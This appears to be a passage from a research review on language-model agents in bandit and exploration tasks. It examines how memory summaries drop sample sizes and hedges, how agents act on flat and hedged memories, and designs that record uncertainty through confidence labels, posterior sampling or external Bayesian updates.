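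Even so, the experiment contradicts the strong version of the rival diagnosis, that the models are equally greedy whatever their memory holds, because the same models explored more when their memory changed. It doesn't show that summaries are harmless, though. The tool still calculated the uncertainty from the full data, whereas a point-estimate summary removes both the individual results and the uncertainty. Losing the individual results might increase exploration and losing the uncertainty might reduce it, and this experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

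Summaries improved exploration in *Failing to Explore*, but its tasks have no noise, so a summary loses nothing by omitting the number of trials. Models also did better when the budget was split into separate runs, each with its own short record, even though the paper proves that splitting can't improve on the best single run. Both results fit context-stickiness, but neither tests the effect of losing sample sizes.

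### Poor choices that are not greedy

"Greedy" may also describe the fault too narrowly. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) gave models and people four buttons. One shows red 90 percent of the time, and the other three each do so 50 percent of the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to name the unusual button. Because the presses earn nothing, the task can measure how well a player gathers evidence separately from how well it draws conclusions.

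Extended reasoning mainly improved the models' conclusions. In eight models, it reduced the accuracy lost through wrong conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average, but the accuracy lost through poor choices of button by only 3.0. With extended reasoning, the models still lost 5.1 points through their choices of button and 2.9 through their conclusions. People lost less through their choices of button (1.5 points) than through their conclusions (5.8).

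But the best strategy in this game is to press the button that currently seems most likely to be the unusual one. The models lost accuracy because they followed their beliefs too loosely, which is nearly the opposite of greed. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of the evidence. Gemini Pro's failure to settle on the best arm in the larger bandit tests also didn't come from too little exploration. Models seem to have a more general weakness in using their beliefs to choose what to try next, and greed is one common form of it.

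### How the two causes combine

A model can be too greedy and also have a summary that omits the counts. The omission harms a greedy model more than a careful one, because a careful model that reads "A works better than B" still tries B now and then, while a greedy model just chooses A.

It also loses an ordinary greedy agent's limited ability to correct itself. The table gives the share of runs in which it stays on the worse arm permanently after one trial of each of the two arms, whose success probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6.

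| Rule | Memory keeps averages and counts | Memory keeps only a fixed verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 26 to 35% | 40% |
| Posterior sampling | 0% | 40% |

(The 40 percent includes half of the ties.) The summary does far more harm to an agent that would otherwise have sampled from the posterior but now treats the recorded conclusion as certain.

If the rival diagnosis is right, the summary matters less for weak models than for strong ones. Putting counts back into the summary helps little while the model ignores them, but leaving them out becomes a serious loss once training or a better prompt makes the model use them.

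### What should happen when only the memory changes

Each explanation predicts something different if a developer keeps the model fixed and changes only its memory.

| Change to the memory | If missing uncertainty is the cause | If the model is greedy anyway | If past results in the prompt hold it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A log of 7 trials becomes "A works better than B" | Less exploration | Same choice at first, fewer corrections later | Possibly more exploration |
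| A log of 70 trials becomes the same sentence | Little change | Little change | Possibly more exploration |
| A summary with averages gains small counts | More exploration | No change | No change |
| The counts rise tenfold, with the same averages | Less exploration | No change | No change |

The first two changes are poor tests on their own. Replacing a log with a sentence also shortens the prompt, removes the repeated arm names and leaves the model less arithmetic to do, and any of these could affect what it does next. The last change is a much better test because the two prompts differ only in the counts.

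In the earlier example, posterior sampling chooses B one time in six after seven trials and almost never after seventy. A fully greedy model would never choose B in either case, and a model that explores at random would choose it equally often in both. A model that chose B one time in twenty after seven trials and almost never after seventy would be using the counts but still exploring too little, so both diagnoses would be partly right.

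## Whether summaries written by language models drop sample sizes and doubt

A summary misleads an agent about the strength of its evidence only if the summary leaves that evidence out, so it matters whether language models do this. People in organizations often do. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon used the term "uncertainty absorption" for drawing an inference from a body of evidence and passing on the inference instead of the evidence. For example, a buyer who has tried two suppliers might report only that one is more reliable. The manager who reads the report can't tell whether the buyer has seen three deliveries or three hundred, and has to trust the buyer's judgment.

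An agent that replaces "tool A answered 3 of 4 queries and tool B answered 1 of 3" with "tool A works better than tool B" turns a count of past cases into a general statement in the present tense. Researchers have counted changes of this kind in summaries of scientific papers.

### From counted cases to general claims

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with their sources, 200 abstracts and 100 full articles. They counted a text as making a general claim if it stated a result without any quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), put it in the present tense or turned it into a recommendation. Across all models, the odds of a general claim were about twice as high for a summary as for the abstract.

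The rates varied greatly between models. The table covers the newer models' summaries of 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already made a general claim.

| Model | Narrow abstracts that it broadened | Broad abstracts that it narrowed | Narrow abstracts that it broadened when asked to be accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 73 of 80 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 of 80 | 3 of 20 | 61 of 80 |
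| DeepSeek | 29 of 80 | 3 of 20 | 67 of 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 of 80 | 5 of 20 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 of 80 | 2 of 20 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 of 80 | 3 of 20 | 8 of 80 |

A model whose errors had no bias would broaden and narrow claims at similar rates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rates were close, at 18 and 15 percent, and Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between the summaries from any of the Claude models and the original abstracts. LLaMA 3.3 was strongly biased toward broadening. It broadened 89 percent of the narrow abstracts and narrowed 10 percent of the broad ones.

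Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a general claim, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. A developer therefore can't assume that asking an agent for a faithful summary will make it keep the limits of its evidence. Asking the models to work step by step had no significant effect, but setting the temperature to 0 instead of 0.7 lowered the odds of a general claim by 76 percent.

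Summarizing does not always have this effect. For the 100 full articles, all medical, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries that experts had written for a medical review service. These did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained general claims. The odds of a general claim were nearly five times as high in summaries by the GPT-4 models and DeepSeek as in those by the experts.

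In one case, the original reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for them, a claim that leaves out the doses, the duration and the comparison with a placebo.

This is good evidence that many models drop the limits of a finding, but only indirect evidence about sample sizes. A summary could give the number of patients and still count as broader if it then stated the finding in the present tense. The broader claims also often contained words such as "suggests" or "may", so they kept some of the doubt.

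*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) counted hedges, words that weaken a claim, in transcripts of Japanese medical videos before and after compression. Conversational hedges tended to disappear, while formal ones increased by a smaller amount. The pattern depended on how the compressed input was designed. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) is about the same kind of distortion when language models rewrite a text.

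*Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark for clinical texts, separates lost facts from lost doubt. It first checks whether a diagnosis still appears in the rewritten text, and only then whether the text presents it as equally uncertain. An agent's summary could likewise leave out tool B altogether, or it could state that B is worse without mentioning that the agent tried it only three times.

### What memory products store

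Agents that work over many sessions often use separate memory software. Products such as mem0 and LangMem have a language model read each conversation and extract short "facts" for later sessions. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested both with five versions of a passing remark about a colleague, Alice, who had supposedly become an administrator. One version came in the middle of a complaint about the coffee machine, and mem0 stored it as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." Both products turned all five versions into flat statements like this one, while a control that stored every message word for word never did.

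Kwon presents this as the loss of a hedge, but the five remarks, though casual, state the promotion as a fact, without a "probably" or "I think". The scores of 100 percent and 0 percent measure only whether the stored text still attributes the claim to someone. The control was bound to score zero because it puts "user:" in front of every message, which counts as an attribution. The comparison shows only that the products drop the source of a claim, and whether they do depends on the model doing the extraction. With GPT-4o-mini, mem0 dropped the source in only two of the five cases.

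Kwon did test explicit hedges on a third product, Zep, which stores facts as a network of dated relations. Across twelve invented people, Zep never turned "probably an admin" into a flat fact, but it recorded a promotion introduced with "rumor has it" as fact in eleven of twelve cases. It also removed the source of an attributed claim all twelve times, though it kept the original message alongside. Whether a summary keeps doubt thus seems to depend a great deal on how the doubt is worded.

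Whether a summary keeps doubt also depends on the instruction. Kwon's default prompt asked the extracting model for durable facts that a later agent could rely on. Agents using the memories it extracted from hedged hearsay wrongly approved 45 percent of requests. When the prompt also asked the model to keep any hedge it found, the rate fell to 10 percent, and memories of confident statements remained usable. At least some of the loss therefore comes from asking the model for facts.

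### How agents read flat and hedged statements

Kwon's phrasing test is the most direct evidence on whether models treat a recorded conclusion as certain or, as a careful reader would, allow that the evidence for it may be weak.

The agent in this test decides whether to grant Alice access to documents. Clearance has four levels: viewer, editor, admin and owner. Alice is a viewer, but the agent's memory wrongly describes her as an admin. The agent can grant or deny a request, or escalate it if it can't reliably determine her clearance. Kwon put different wordings of the false claim directly in the prompt, without using a memory product. The test had 12 scenarios with six requests each. The table shows the rate of wrongly granted requests.

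| Wording in memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| The same, as stated by a user | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Alice is reportedly an admin | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Alice is probably an admin | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
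| The same claim, introduced by "rumor has it" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Recorded but never verified | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The highest possible rate was 0.81, because some requests need more than an admin's clearance. All five models reached that rate when the memory was stated flatly, without a hedge, so they acted on it without reservation. Most hedges lowered the rate sharply.

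Adding "reportedly" to the claim that Alice was an admin barely changed the models' decisions. Their written explanations suggest two different reasons. When GPT-4o-mini and Llama granted a request on this wording, they never mentioned the doubt and treated Alice as an admin. Claude Sonnet mentioned the doubt in 18 of 19 cases but granted the request anyway. Other hedging words had no consistent effect. In a smaller test, Sonnet granted no requests when the claim was worded with "I heard", while Llama treated it exactly like a flat statement.

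A general tendency to grant requests can't explain the results. When Alice really was an admin but the memory flatly described her as a viewer, all three models that Kwon tested wrongly denied her every time. When the wording was changed to "probably only a viewer", Sonnet and Llama no longer did so, but GPT-4o-mini still denied every request.

Hedges worked less well on numbers. In a second task, the agent approved expenses against a remaining budget that its memory overstated. When the memory gave the figure without a hedge, every model wrongly approved 38 percent of requests, again the maximum. Adding "probably around" before the figure cut the rate to 5 percent for Claude Haiku, but only to 33 percent for Sonnet and 30 percent for Llama, and not at all for the other two. This task more closely resembles a summary that gives success rates, so a note that tool A succeeds "probably around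 75 percent" of the time may affect an agent much as the bare figure would.

Stronger models seem to handle hedges better. GPT-5.4's rate of wrong grants was zero after "probably", "may" or "might", and 5 percent after the three hearsay wordings, compared with 37 percent for Sonnet. GPT-5.4 was not tested on the budget task.

These results support the claim that models accept a conclusion when it is stated without uncertainty, but they do not show that a hedge would make an agent explore. An agent that doubts its memory in the access task can escalate without a penalty, whereas one that doubts "tool A works better" has to use a query on a tool that will probably do worse.

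Kwon also tested facts that later stopped being true. In four constructed sessions, a user mentions that Alice has become an admin, and the conversation moves on. If someone later mentions in the same session that she has lost the role, both mem0 and LangMem update the record, and the agent, Claude Sonnet, wrongly grants none of 16 requests. If the change happens outside the session, both keep the old statement, and Sonnet wrongly grants 69 percent of requests with mem0 and 75 percent with LangMem.

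Summarizing is only partly to blame here, because a word-for-word record would not have contained the correction either. Kwon did not include such a record in this comparison. Kwon argues that nothing in the stored fact shows its age, but mem0 recorded an approximate date in the printed example. LangMem stored that the promotion took place "last week", which stops being true a week later.

Kwon is a single independent researcher, and all the scenarios are constructed. The models ran at temperature 0, so the rates describe how they handled these particular requests, not how agents behave in general. Flat and hedged wordings still produced different results at temperature 0.7. But the tests of what gets stored used five remarks and twelve invented people, and nobody knows how often such memories arise in ordinary use.

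### Wrong deductions and false memories

Lidayan and colleagues read the running summaries of three models and found that lost doubt was not the main fault. Their agents rewrote the summary after every step and chose the next action from the summary alone. Success fell by up to 50 percent for DeepSeek V3, 58 percent for DeepSeek R1 and 17 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on the task, compared with the same model reading its full history. In the tasks with a clear gap, agents that wrote the same kind of summary but could also read the full history generally did better than agents that had only the summary. The harm therefore came from losing the history, not from the extra work of writing summaries.

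The summaries left things out and also contained errors that carried over from one step to the next. Some errors were wrong deductions from a new result, and others misstated earlier steps. Both kinds were most common in the word game Wordle and the code-breaking game Mastermind, which need careful reasoning. Lidayan and colleagues identified these causes by inspection and did not count them, so we can't say what share of the losses each explains.

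A wrong deduction can also remove doubt, even when there is no sample size to drop. In one of their examples, a model assumes that the four-digit code in Mastermind can't contain the same digit twice. That leaves 5,040 of the 10,000 possible codes, so the model has ruled out almost half of them without evidence.

In these games, results often contradicted the models' wrong beliefs, and the models then corrected themselves, though sometimes too late to win. A bandit agent that no longer chooses an arm gets no results that could correct a wrong belief about it.

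Language models can also express doubt in their summaries without being instructed to. Lidayan and colleagues print two such summaries from a game of Twenty Questions in which the answer was "waistcoat". After 15 questions, Gemini listed every answer so far and added, "My confidence in any specific name is now low." DeepSeek R1 listed several candidates for the item's name but expressed no doubt that it was a strapless bridal garment, which was wrong.

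In these games the secret never changes and most answers are not random, so there is no sample size for a summary to omit. An agent's uncertainty consists of the possibilities it has not yet ruled out. The experiments show that models can be poor at maintaining a summary, but they don't measure whether models leave out sample sizes, which is the omission that matters in a bandit.

### Training a model to write better summaries

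Lidayan and colleagues trained small models to reduce the gap by rewarding good summaries as well as success. In a game about finding a three-character code, a program calculated which characters were still possible at each position, and a summary earned the summary reward only if it matched that result exactly. Summaries that ruled out too much failed, as did those that ruled out too little, so the reward encouraged the models to record what was still uncertain as well as what they had learned.

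A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the reward made an average of 9.0 wrong guesses per game. The same model made 10.8 when trained only on success and 9.7 when trained with the full history instead of summaries. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with the reward did as well as one with the full history and used about half the memory.

A program can only check summaries in this way if its designer knows what a correct one contains. For other tasks, Lidayan and colleagues reward a summary if it lets the model reconstruct the latest observation:

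$$f(b_{t+1}) = \log \pi_\theta\left(o_t \mid p_I, b_t, a_t, b_{t+1}\right).$$

Here $b_t$ is the old summary, $b_{t+1}$ the new one, $a_t$ the action, $o_t$ the observation that followed and $p_I$ the task instructions. The reward is the log probability that the model $\pi_\theta$ assigns to $o_t$ given the other four.

They did not apply this to a bandit, but we can work out what it would favor. If the old summary records 3 successes in 4 tries for tool A and the new one records 4 in 5, the latest result must have been a success. The model can give it a probability of 1, and the reward is 0, the highest possible value. If both summaries state only that tool A works better, the model has to guess. For a tool that succeeds 75 percent of the time, even the best guess earns on average

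$$0.75 \ln 0.75 + 0.25 \ln 0.25 \approx -0.56.$$

The reward would thus favor counts over a bare verdict. But "the last query succeeded" would also get the maximum reward, and the next summary could drop that sentence again. Only the reward for success over the whole task would discourage this.

In a programming task where the agent had to question a simulated user, models with the full history solved 39.3 percent of problems. With summaries, they solved 31.4 percent when trained only on success and 35.6 percent with the reconstruction reward. The summaries also became longer with this reward, which suggests that the earlier ones had left out useful material.

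Lidayan and colleagues also tested penalizing the longest summary in each run if it exceeded a set length. In a task with many search queries, this cut the longest summaries by more than half with little loss of accuracy. Such a penalty could in principle encourage a model to drop sample sizes, though removing a few digits saves very little space.

### Lessons that lose their conditions

Many agents also keep lessons from earlier tasks and revise them as they gain experience. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that this kind of memory often helps at first and then gets worse. Much of their evidence comes from ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of colored grids.

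In one experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote lessons from the correct solutions to 19 puzzles that it had already solved without any memory, working through one puzzle at a time. By the tenth pass, with those lessons in the prompt, it solved only 10 of the 19. (In the paper's abstract, 54 percent is the share of failures, but in the main text it is roughly the share that GPT-5.4 still solved.) When it wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

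Choosing puzzles that a model has just solved exaggerates the drop, because some of those successes were luck. In a fairer comparison, with ten repeated runs on 33 puzzles, GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5 percent without memory, 55.1 percent after one pass of writing lessons and 38.5 percent after ten passes.

Newer models that managed their own memory files showed a similar pattern over 400 steps. GPT-5.5's score rose from 78 percent without memory to 80 percent and then fell to 68. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 40 to 58 percent and then fell to 48. GLM 5.2 ended at its starting score, and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended 10 points below its own.

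Zhang and colleagues varied what GPT-5.4 could see and change when it updated its lessons, to find out which part of the process causes the damage.

| Method of updating | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrites earlier lessons | 43.2% |
| Adds lessons and sees the earlier ones, but can't change them | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes lessons, but can't edit them | 64.0% |
| Adds lessons without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
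| Keeps the raw records and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

They call rewriting the most damaging single step. Yet banning it raised accuracy by only 6.8 points, while among the versions that only add lessons, hiding the earlier lessons from the model raised it by 20. An early conclusion apparently influences how the model interprets later evidence. The feedback loop that Liao and colleagues described, in which a stored conclusion gains unwarranted support, can therefore begin while the model is writing its memory, before the agent has chosen any action.

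One of the faults that Zhang and colleagues describe resembles the broad claims in summaries of scientific papers. A lesson loses the conditions under which it holds, and the agent applies it where it doesn't belong. In a simulated household, lessons about picking up an object and putting it somewhere interfered with tasks in which the agent had to clean the object first. Across a series of 15 science tasks, a memory that the model kept revising accumulated overgeneralized lessons at about five times the rate of memories written separately for each task. Another language model classified the lessons, so the figure is approximate.

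Raw records were usually at least as useful as lessons. On one set of everyday app tasks, though, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 74 percent with one of the lesson-writing methods and at most 70 percent with raw records. And because a raw record keeps everything, it's unclear whether its advantage comes from the facts, the conditions or the number of attempts.

### The missing count

How often summaries lose doubt varies widely. In one product, one hedge was lost in none of twelve cases and another in eleven. Across different models, doubt was lost in 18 to 89 percent of narrow abstracts. There is no rate for lost facts, because Lidayan et al. and Zhang et al. measured how much worse agents performed but did not count the facts missing from their summaries.

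None of these studies gave a model a log of noisy trials and checked whether its summary included the number of trials for each option. The scientific abstracts came closest, since trial reports usually give their sample size, but Peters and Chin-Yee coded how conclusions were worded, not whether the summaries kept the sample size. A study of this kind would also have to check whether the counts are correct, because a model that misremembers its guesses in Mastermind might well write "4 tries" after making six.

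Even a low rate of omission would matter for an agent that summarizes repeatedly. If each new summary had a 95 percent chance of keeping the counts, they would remain after twenty rounds only about 36 percent of the time. A later model could add a caveat to a conclusion that looked too confident, but it could not recover the counts once the log was gone.

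## Whether putting the uncertainty back restores exploration

A developer can make the agent record its uncertainty, or have a program calculate it, rather than rely on each new summary to keep the counts. This restores exploration only if the record contains the right uncertainty and the agent acts on it. GPT-4 had the right record when it read a table of counts, but without a prompt to reason, it still mostly chose greedily.

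### Confidence labels

In Agent-BRACE, Singh and colleagues' system, the memory is a list of short claims about the environment, each labelled confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. After every step, a belief model reads the goal, the old list and the new observation, and writes a new list. A policy model then reads the goal, the new list and the observation, and chooses the next action. Neither model receives the rest of the history, so the input stays about the same length however long the task takes.

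Singh and colleagues trained both models together by reinforcement learning. The policy model earned a reward only when the agent completed the task. The reward for the belief model was

$$R^{\text{belief}} = r^{\text{format}} \times \tfrac{1}{4}\left(r^{\text{tracking}} + r^{\text{correct}} + r^{\text{diversity}} + r^{\text{success}}\right).$$

The first factor is zero if the list doesn't have the required form. The terms in the bracket reward the model for updates that follow from the observation, for claims and labels that match the true state of the environment, for varied use of the seven labels, and for success in the task. The diversity term is meant to stop the model from marking everything as confirmed. It may also reduce accuracy late in a task, when many claims should be marked as confirmed.

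The tests used three kinds of text game (quests, treasure hunts and cooking), with up to 100 steps per game. The models had trained only on quests. The table shows the average percentage of games that each agent completed.

| Agent | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-BRACE with seven labels | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Agent-BRACE with two labels | 68.3 | 65.3 |
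| Agent-BRACE, only the policy model trained | 51.3 | 56.7 |
| Plain summary, only the policy model trained | 39.4 | 45.3 |
| Full history, trained to act directly | 58.3 | 74.0 |
| MEM1, an existing summary-based agent | 37.3 | 45.0 |

The labeled list beat the plain summary by more than 30 points, but the labels explain only part of this gap, because the belief model had been trained and the summarizer had not. When neither was trained, the list's advantage was about 12 points, and some of that may come from splitting the record into separate claims under fixed headings such as location and inventory.

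Reducing the seven labels to "confirmed" and "unknown" is a better test because it leaves the rest of the design in place. Success fell by 4.5 points for the smaller model and 14 points for the larger one, so graded labels seem to help. But even the two-label version separates what the agent knows from what it doesn't, so this comparison doesn't test an agent that keeps no record of uncertainty. Agent-BRACE also didn't always do better than the full history. In the cooking games, the larger model completed 69.0 percent with Agent-BRACE and 75.5 percent when trained to act directly.

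The labels were not accurate probabilities. Singh and colleagues gave each label a number, such as 0.75 for "probable", and calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between that number and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). It fell from 0.40 at the start of a game to 0.28. Both values are worse than the 0.25 that an agent would score by always answering 50 percent, although Singh and colleagues describe the result as below 0.25. The scale may partly explain the poor scores, because it counts "unknown" as a probability of zero. A true claim labeled "unknown" therefore gets the worst possible score, even though the model only recorded that it didn't know.

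The hidden facts in these games are fixed, and the experiment measured success, not regret. In a bandit, a label such as "probable" could give the agent most of what it needs for its next choice. After the trials in the earlier example (3 successes in 4 for A, 1 in 3 for B), posterior sampling would choose B one time in six, and "A works better than B: probable" conveys roughly that probability.

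The label is less useful for learning from the next result. Suppose A had succeeded in 265 of 500 trials and B in 250 of 500. The probability that B is better would again be about 17 percent, so the label would be the same. One more failure of A raises that probability to 26 percent after the seven trials, but only to 18 percent after the thousand. An agent that kept the label but not the counts can't tell which update is right.

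### A posterior in words

Arumugam and Griffiths gave their agent a written record of its uncertainty and a procedure for using it, with separate models for sampling, acting and updating. They tested this with GPT-4o for 100 rounds on the five-armed bandit from Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiments. The initial record gave each arm's success probability a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1). This was enough to make the updating model count successes and failures for every arm.

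The agent therefore had a summary with counts, but with the sampling model at temperature 1 or below, the hypothesis in many runs still favored the arm with the most successes so far. Arumugam and Griffiths expect this to produce linear regret in longer runs. At a temperature of 1.2, the agent's choices were closer to those of ordinary posterior sampling, and its regret after 100 rounds was even lower. That small advantage is weak evidence of better exploration, because there were only 20 runs and an agent can do well in a run this short by exploring too little, as GPT-4 did when it happened to find the best arm early.

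In this task, a program could have done the sampling with one line of code that uses the two counts to draw random numbers from a beta distribution. Those draws would have the correct spread. A language model becomes useful for sampling when the hypotheses are not numbers.

The other tasks included two games of this kind. In the first, the agent had eight attempts to find a code of three different digits. After each digit, it received feedback on whether the digit was in the right place, elsewhere in the code or absent. The second was Wordle, with five-letter words and six attempts. In these games, the sampling model proposes a code or word it considers possible. This agent had lower regret in both games than the other language-model agents, although its prompts contained no instruction to explore.

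Reflexion, the agent that keeps written lessons, did worse. Its early lessons were mostly to try untested digits or letters, and they became specific only when little uncertainty remained. In Wordle, every agent improved with DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, but even the best rival agent using it did not significantly outperform the posterior-sampling agent using GPT-4o. The feedback in these games contains no noise, so the results show the value of keeping alternatives open but provide no evidence about sample sizes.

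Another task, RiverSwim, does have noise. An agent starts at the downstream end of a river and has six moves per attempt. Arumugam and Griffiths shortened the river to three positions. Swimming downstream always works, and doing so at the starting point earns a reward of 0.005. Swimming upstream succeeds 35 percent of the time and occasionally pushes the agent back, but the reward at the far end is 1. An agent that tries to swim upstream three times will fail all three times 27 percent of the time, so three failures in a row are weak evidence against going upstream.

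Reflexion gave up after failed attempts and settled for the small reward, as the argument about summaries predicts for an agent whose memory holds lessons without counts. However, an agent that kept its full history often made the same mistake, and missing counts can't explain its failures. It fell back on the small reward in 60 percent of its 40 runs. In just over 25 percent, it found the best strategy by luck and kept to it.

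The posterior-sampling agent also failed at first, because GPT-4o could not maintain the long record of rewards and movements. When Arumugam and Griffiths replaced GPT-4o with o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, the agent's regret went from linear to sublinear, on a par with the classic algorithm. The same change hardly affected Reflexion's results and made the full-history agent worse. The improvement therefore required both the procedure and a model that could carry it out. The agent's planning broke down again on a longer river.

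This is the strongest evidence so far that an agent with its uncertainty written down can explore well when rewards are noisy. But it is evidence only for the design as a whole, because Reflexion differs from that design in what it stores in memory, how it chooses actions and how it divides work among model calls.

### Statistics kept outside the model

If language models are unreliable at maintaining a posterior, a program can maintain it for them. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) does this for tasks in which the rules are known and only the current state is hidden. After each observation, the program applies Bayes' rule and puts the resulting probabilities in the model's prompt instead of the history.

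The clearest test is the Tiger problem. A tiger is behind one of two doors. The agent gets a reward of 10 for opening the other door and −100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, for a reward of −1, which correctly indicates the tiger's door 85 percent of the time. After a single reading, opening the door more likely to be safe has an expected reward of $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 = -6.5$, so the agent should listen again. If a second reading agrees with the first, the probability that this door is safe rises to 97 percent, and the expected reward for opening it rises to about 6.7.

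When given the exact probabilities, GPT-4o listened 1.45 times on average, despite the penalty for listening, and opened the right door in 38 of 40 runs. One comparison agent saw only the latest observation, and another wrote its own belief in prose. Both opened a door after the first observation in every run, and each chose correctly 32 times.

The agents clearly differed in how much they listened, but the evidence that their results differed is weaker. If their success rates were equal, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 9 percent of the time. In another 25 runs with the same settings, the agent with exact probabilities was right in 21, or 84 percent. Chattopadhayay and Halder also write that the confidence interval for this agent's average return excludes zero, but the interval they print, −4.41 to 8.24, includes it.

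Another version suggests that GPT-4o did respond to the uncertainty in its prompt. When the program ignored all observations, the probabilities stayed at 50 percent each, and in 23 of 25 runs the model kept listening until it ran out of time.

Exact probabilities would not necessarily make an agent explore in a bandit. Chattopadhayay and Halder's design prompts the model to choose the action with the highest expected immediate reward. In the Tiger problem, that rule leads to more listening because opening a door too early has a negative expected reward. In a bandit, the same rule is greedy because it always selects the arm with the highest average. An agent can get stuck even with a perfect posterior if its instructions leave out the value of information.

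The comparison with the prose belief has another weakness. The probabilities extracted from the prose averaged exactly 50 percent for each door, which is also the value the evaluation assigned when it could not find usable probabilities in the text. So the experiment can't show whether the model failed to write down its uncertainty or wrote it down and ignored it. Chattopadhayay and Halder planned two tests that would have helped, one with only the most likely state in the prompt and one with the exact posterior described in prose, but they ran neither because of the cost. In a larger task with 64 hidden states, the results were inconclusive, and the agent with the prose belief had the highest average return. The paper's abstract nevertheless claims improvements in both tasks.

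Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need LLMs?*, used a program to calculate uncertainty from the model's own answers. For each arm, they asked a language model several times to predict the reward, with the temperature at 0.6. The program calculated the mean $\hat\mu_a$ and the standard deviation $\hat\sigma_a$ of the answers for arm $a$, and chose the arm with the highest score

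$$S(a) = \hat\mu_a + \beta\hat\sigma_a,$$

where $\beta = 1$. This works like UCB, with the spread of the answers as the exploration bonus. In a second version, each answer predicted the rewards of all arms together.

They measured regret in a simulated movie recommendation task with six kinds of reward and five runs of each. The numerical rules in the last column made choices without a language model.

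| How the reward depends on the context | Model chooses directly | Separate predictions with spread | Joint predictions with spread | Best numerical rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features extracted from text | 11.5 | 17.2 | 2.6 | 8.2 |
| Score given by a language model | 36.0 | 40.0 | 35.6 | 43.2 |
| Linear function of numbers | 190.0 | 54.2 | 65.7 | 36.6 |
| Polynomial | 302.7 | 378.6 | 374.2 | 317.1 |
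| Piecewise linear | 346.6 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 152.8 |
| Sines and exponentials | 43.7 | 23.2 | 103.7 | 23.0 |

Separate predictions had lower regret than direct choice for three of the six rewards, and joint predictions did for four. The large gains came mainly in the numerical tasks, where a numerical rule was about as good or better. We can't attribute the gains to the spread, because predicting a reward is a different task from choosing an arm, and the comparison didn't include $\beta = 0$, which would have used the same predictions greedily.

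The spread also mixes real uncertainty with the randomness of the model's output, as Berdica and colleagues note, so it doesn't measure the amount of evidence alone. If a model answers "0.7" every time after a single trial, the spread is zero even though there is very little evidence. An arm can also keep its bonus after a thousand trials because the model alternates between "0.7" and "0.8".

### Why random wording is not posterior sampling

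Temperature acts on the words a model might produce next. The model gives each possible token $i$ a score $z_i$ and selects it with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. A higher temperature makes all the probabilities more equal, whether the scores differ because of evidence or because one word is more common than another.

Suppose a model is given the results of the seven trials and, at temperature 1, the odds that it chooses A over B are 1,000 to 1. Raising the temperature to 1.2 reduces the odds to about 316 to 1, but posterior sampling would choose A with odds of only 5 to 1. Matching those odds would take a temperature of about 4.3, at which a model would probably write nonsense. No fixed temperature can match posterior sampling after both seven and seventy trials unless the model's scores already reflect the number of trials.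 This may be why temperature 1 made so little difference to GPT-4's failures in the earlier bandit experiments.

Temperature had more effect in Arumugam and Griffiths' agent, perhaps because the sampling model wrote out a hypothesis about every arm before another model chose one. But the right amount of variation still depends on the counts. For A, correct draws have a standard deviation of 0.18 after the seven trials and 0.07 after the seventy, so a temperature that gives the right spread after seven may not give it after seventy.

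In tasks with many steps, how often the agent draws a hypothesis also matters. Suppose the agent in RiverSwim gives a probability of one in six to the hypothesis that swimming upstream is worthwhile. With posterior sampling, it draws a hypothesis once per attempt and acts on it throughout, so it swims upstream for all six moves in one attempt out of six. If it instead randomized each action separately, with the same one-in-six chance of swimming upstream, it would make all six moves upstream in only one attempt out of 46,656 and would spend most of its time near the start.

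Monea and colleagues took the randomness from the memory instead. As Arumugam and Griffiths describe the method, the agent includes each past episode in the prompt with some probability $p$ and draws a new selection before every choice. For a bandit there is a good reason to expect this to work. If an arm has $n$ results with average $m$, the average of a random selection varies around $m$ with a variance of about

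$$\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{m(1-m)}{n}.$$

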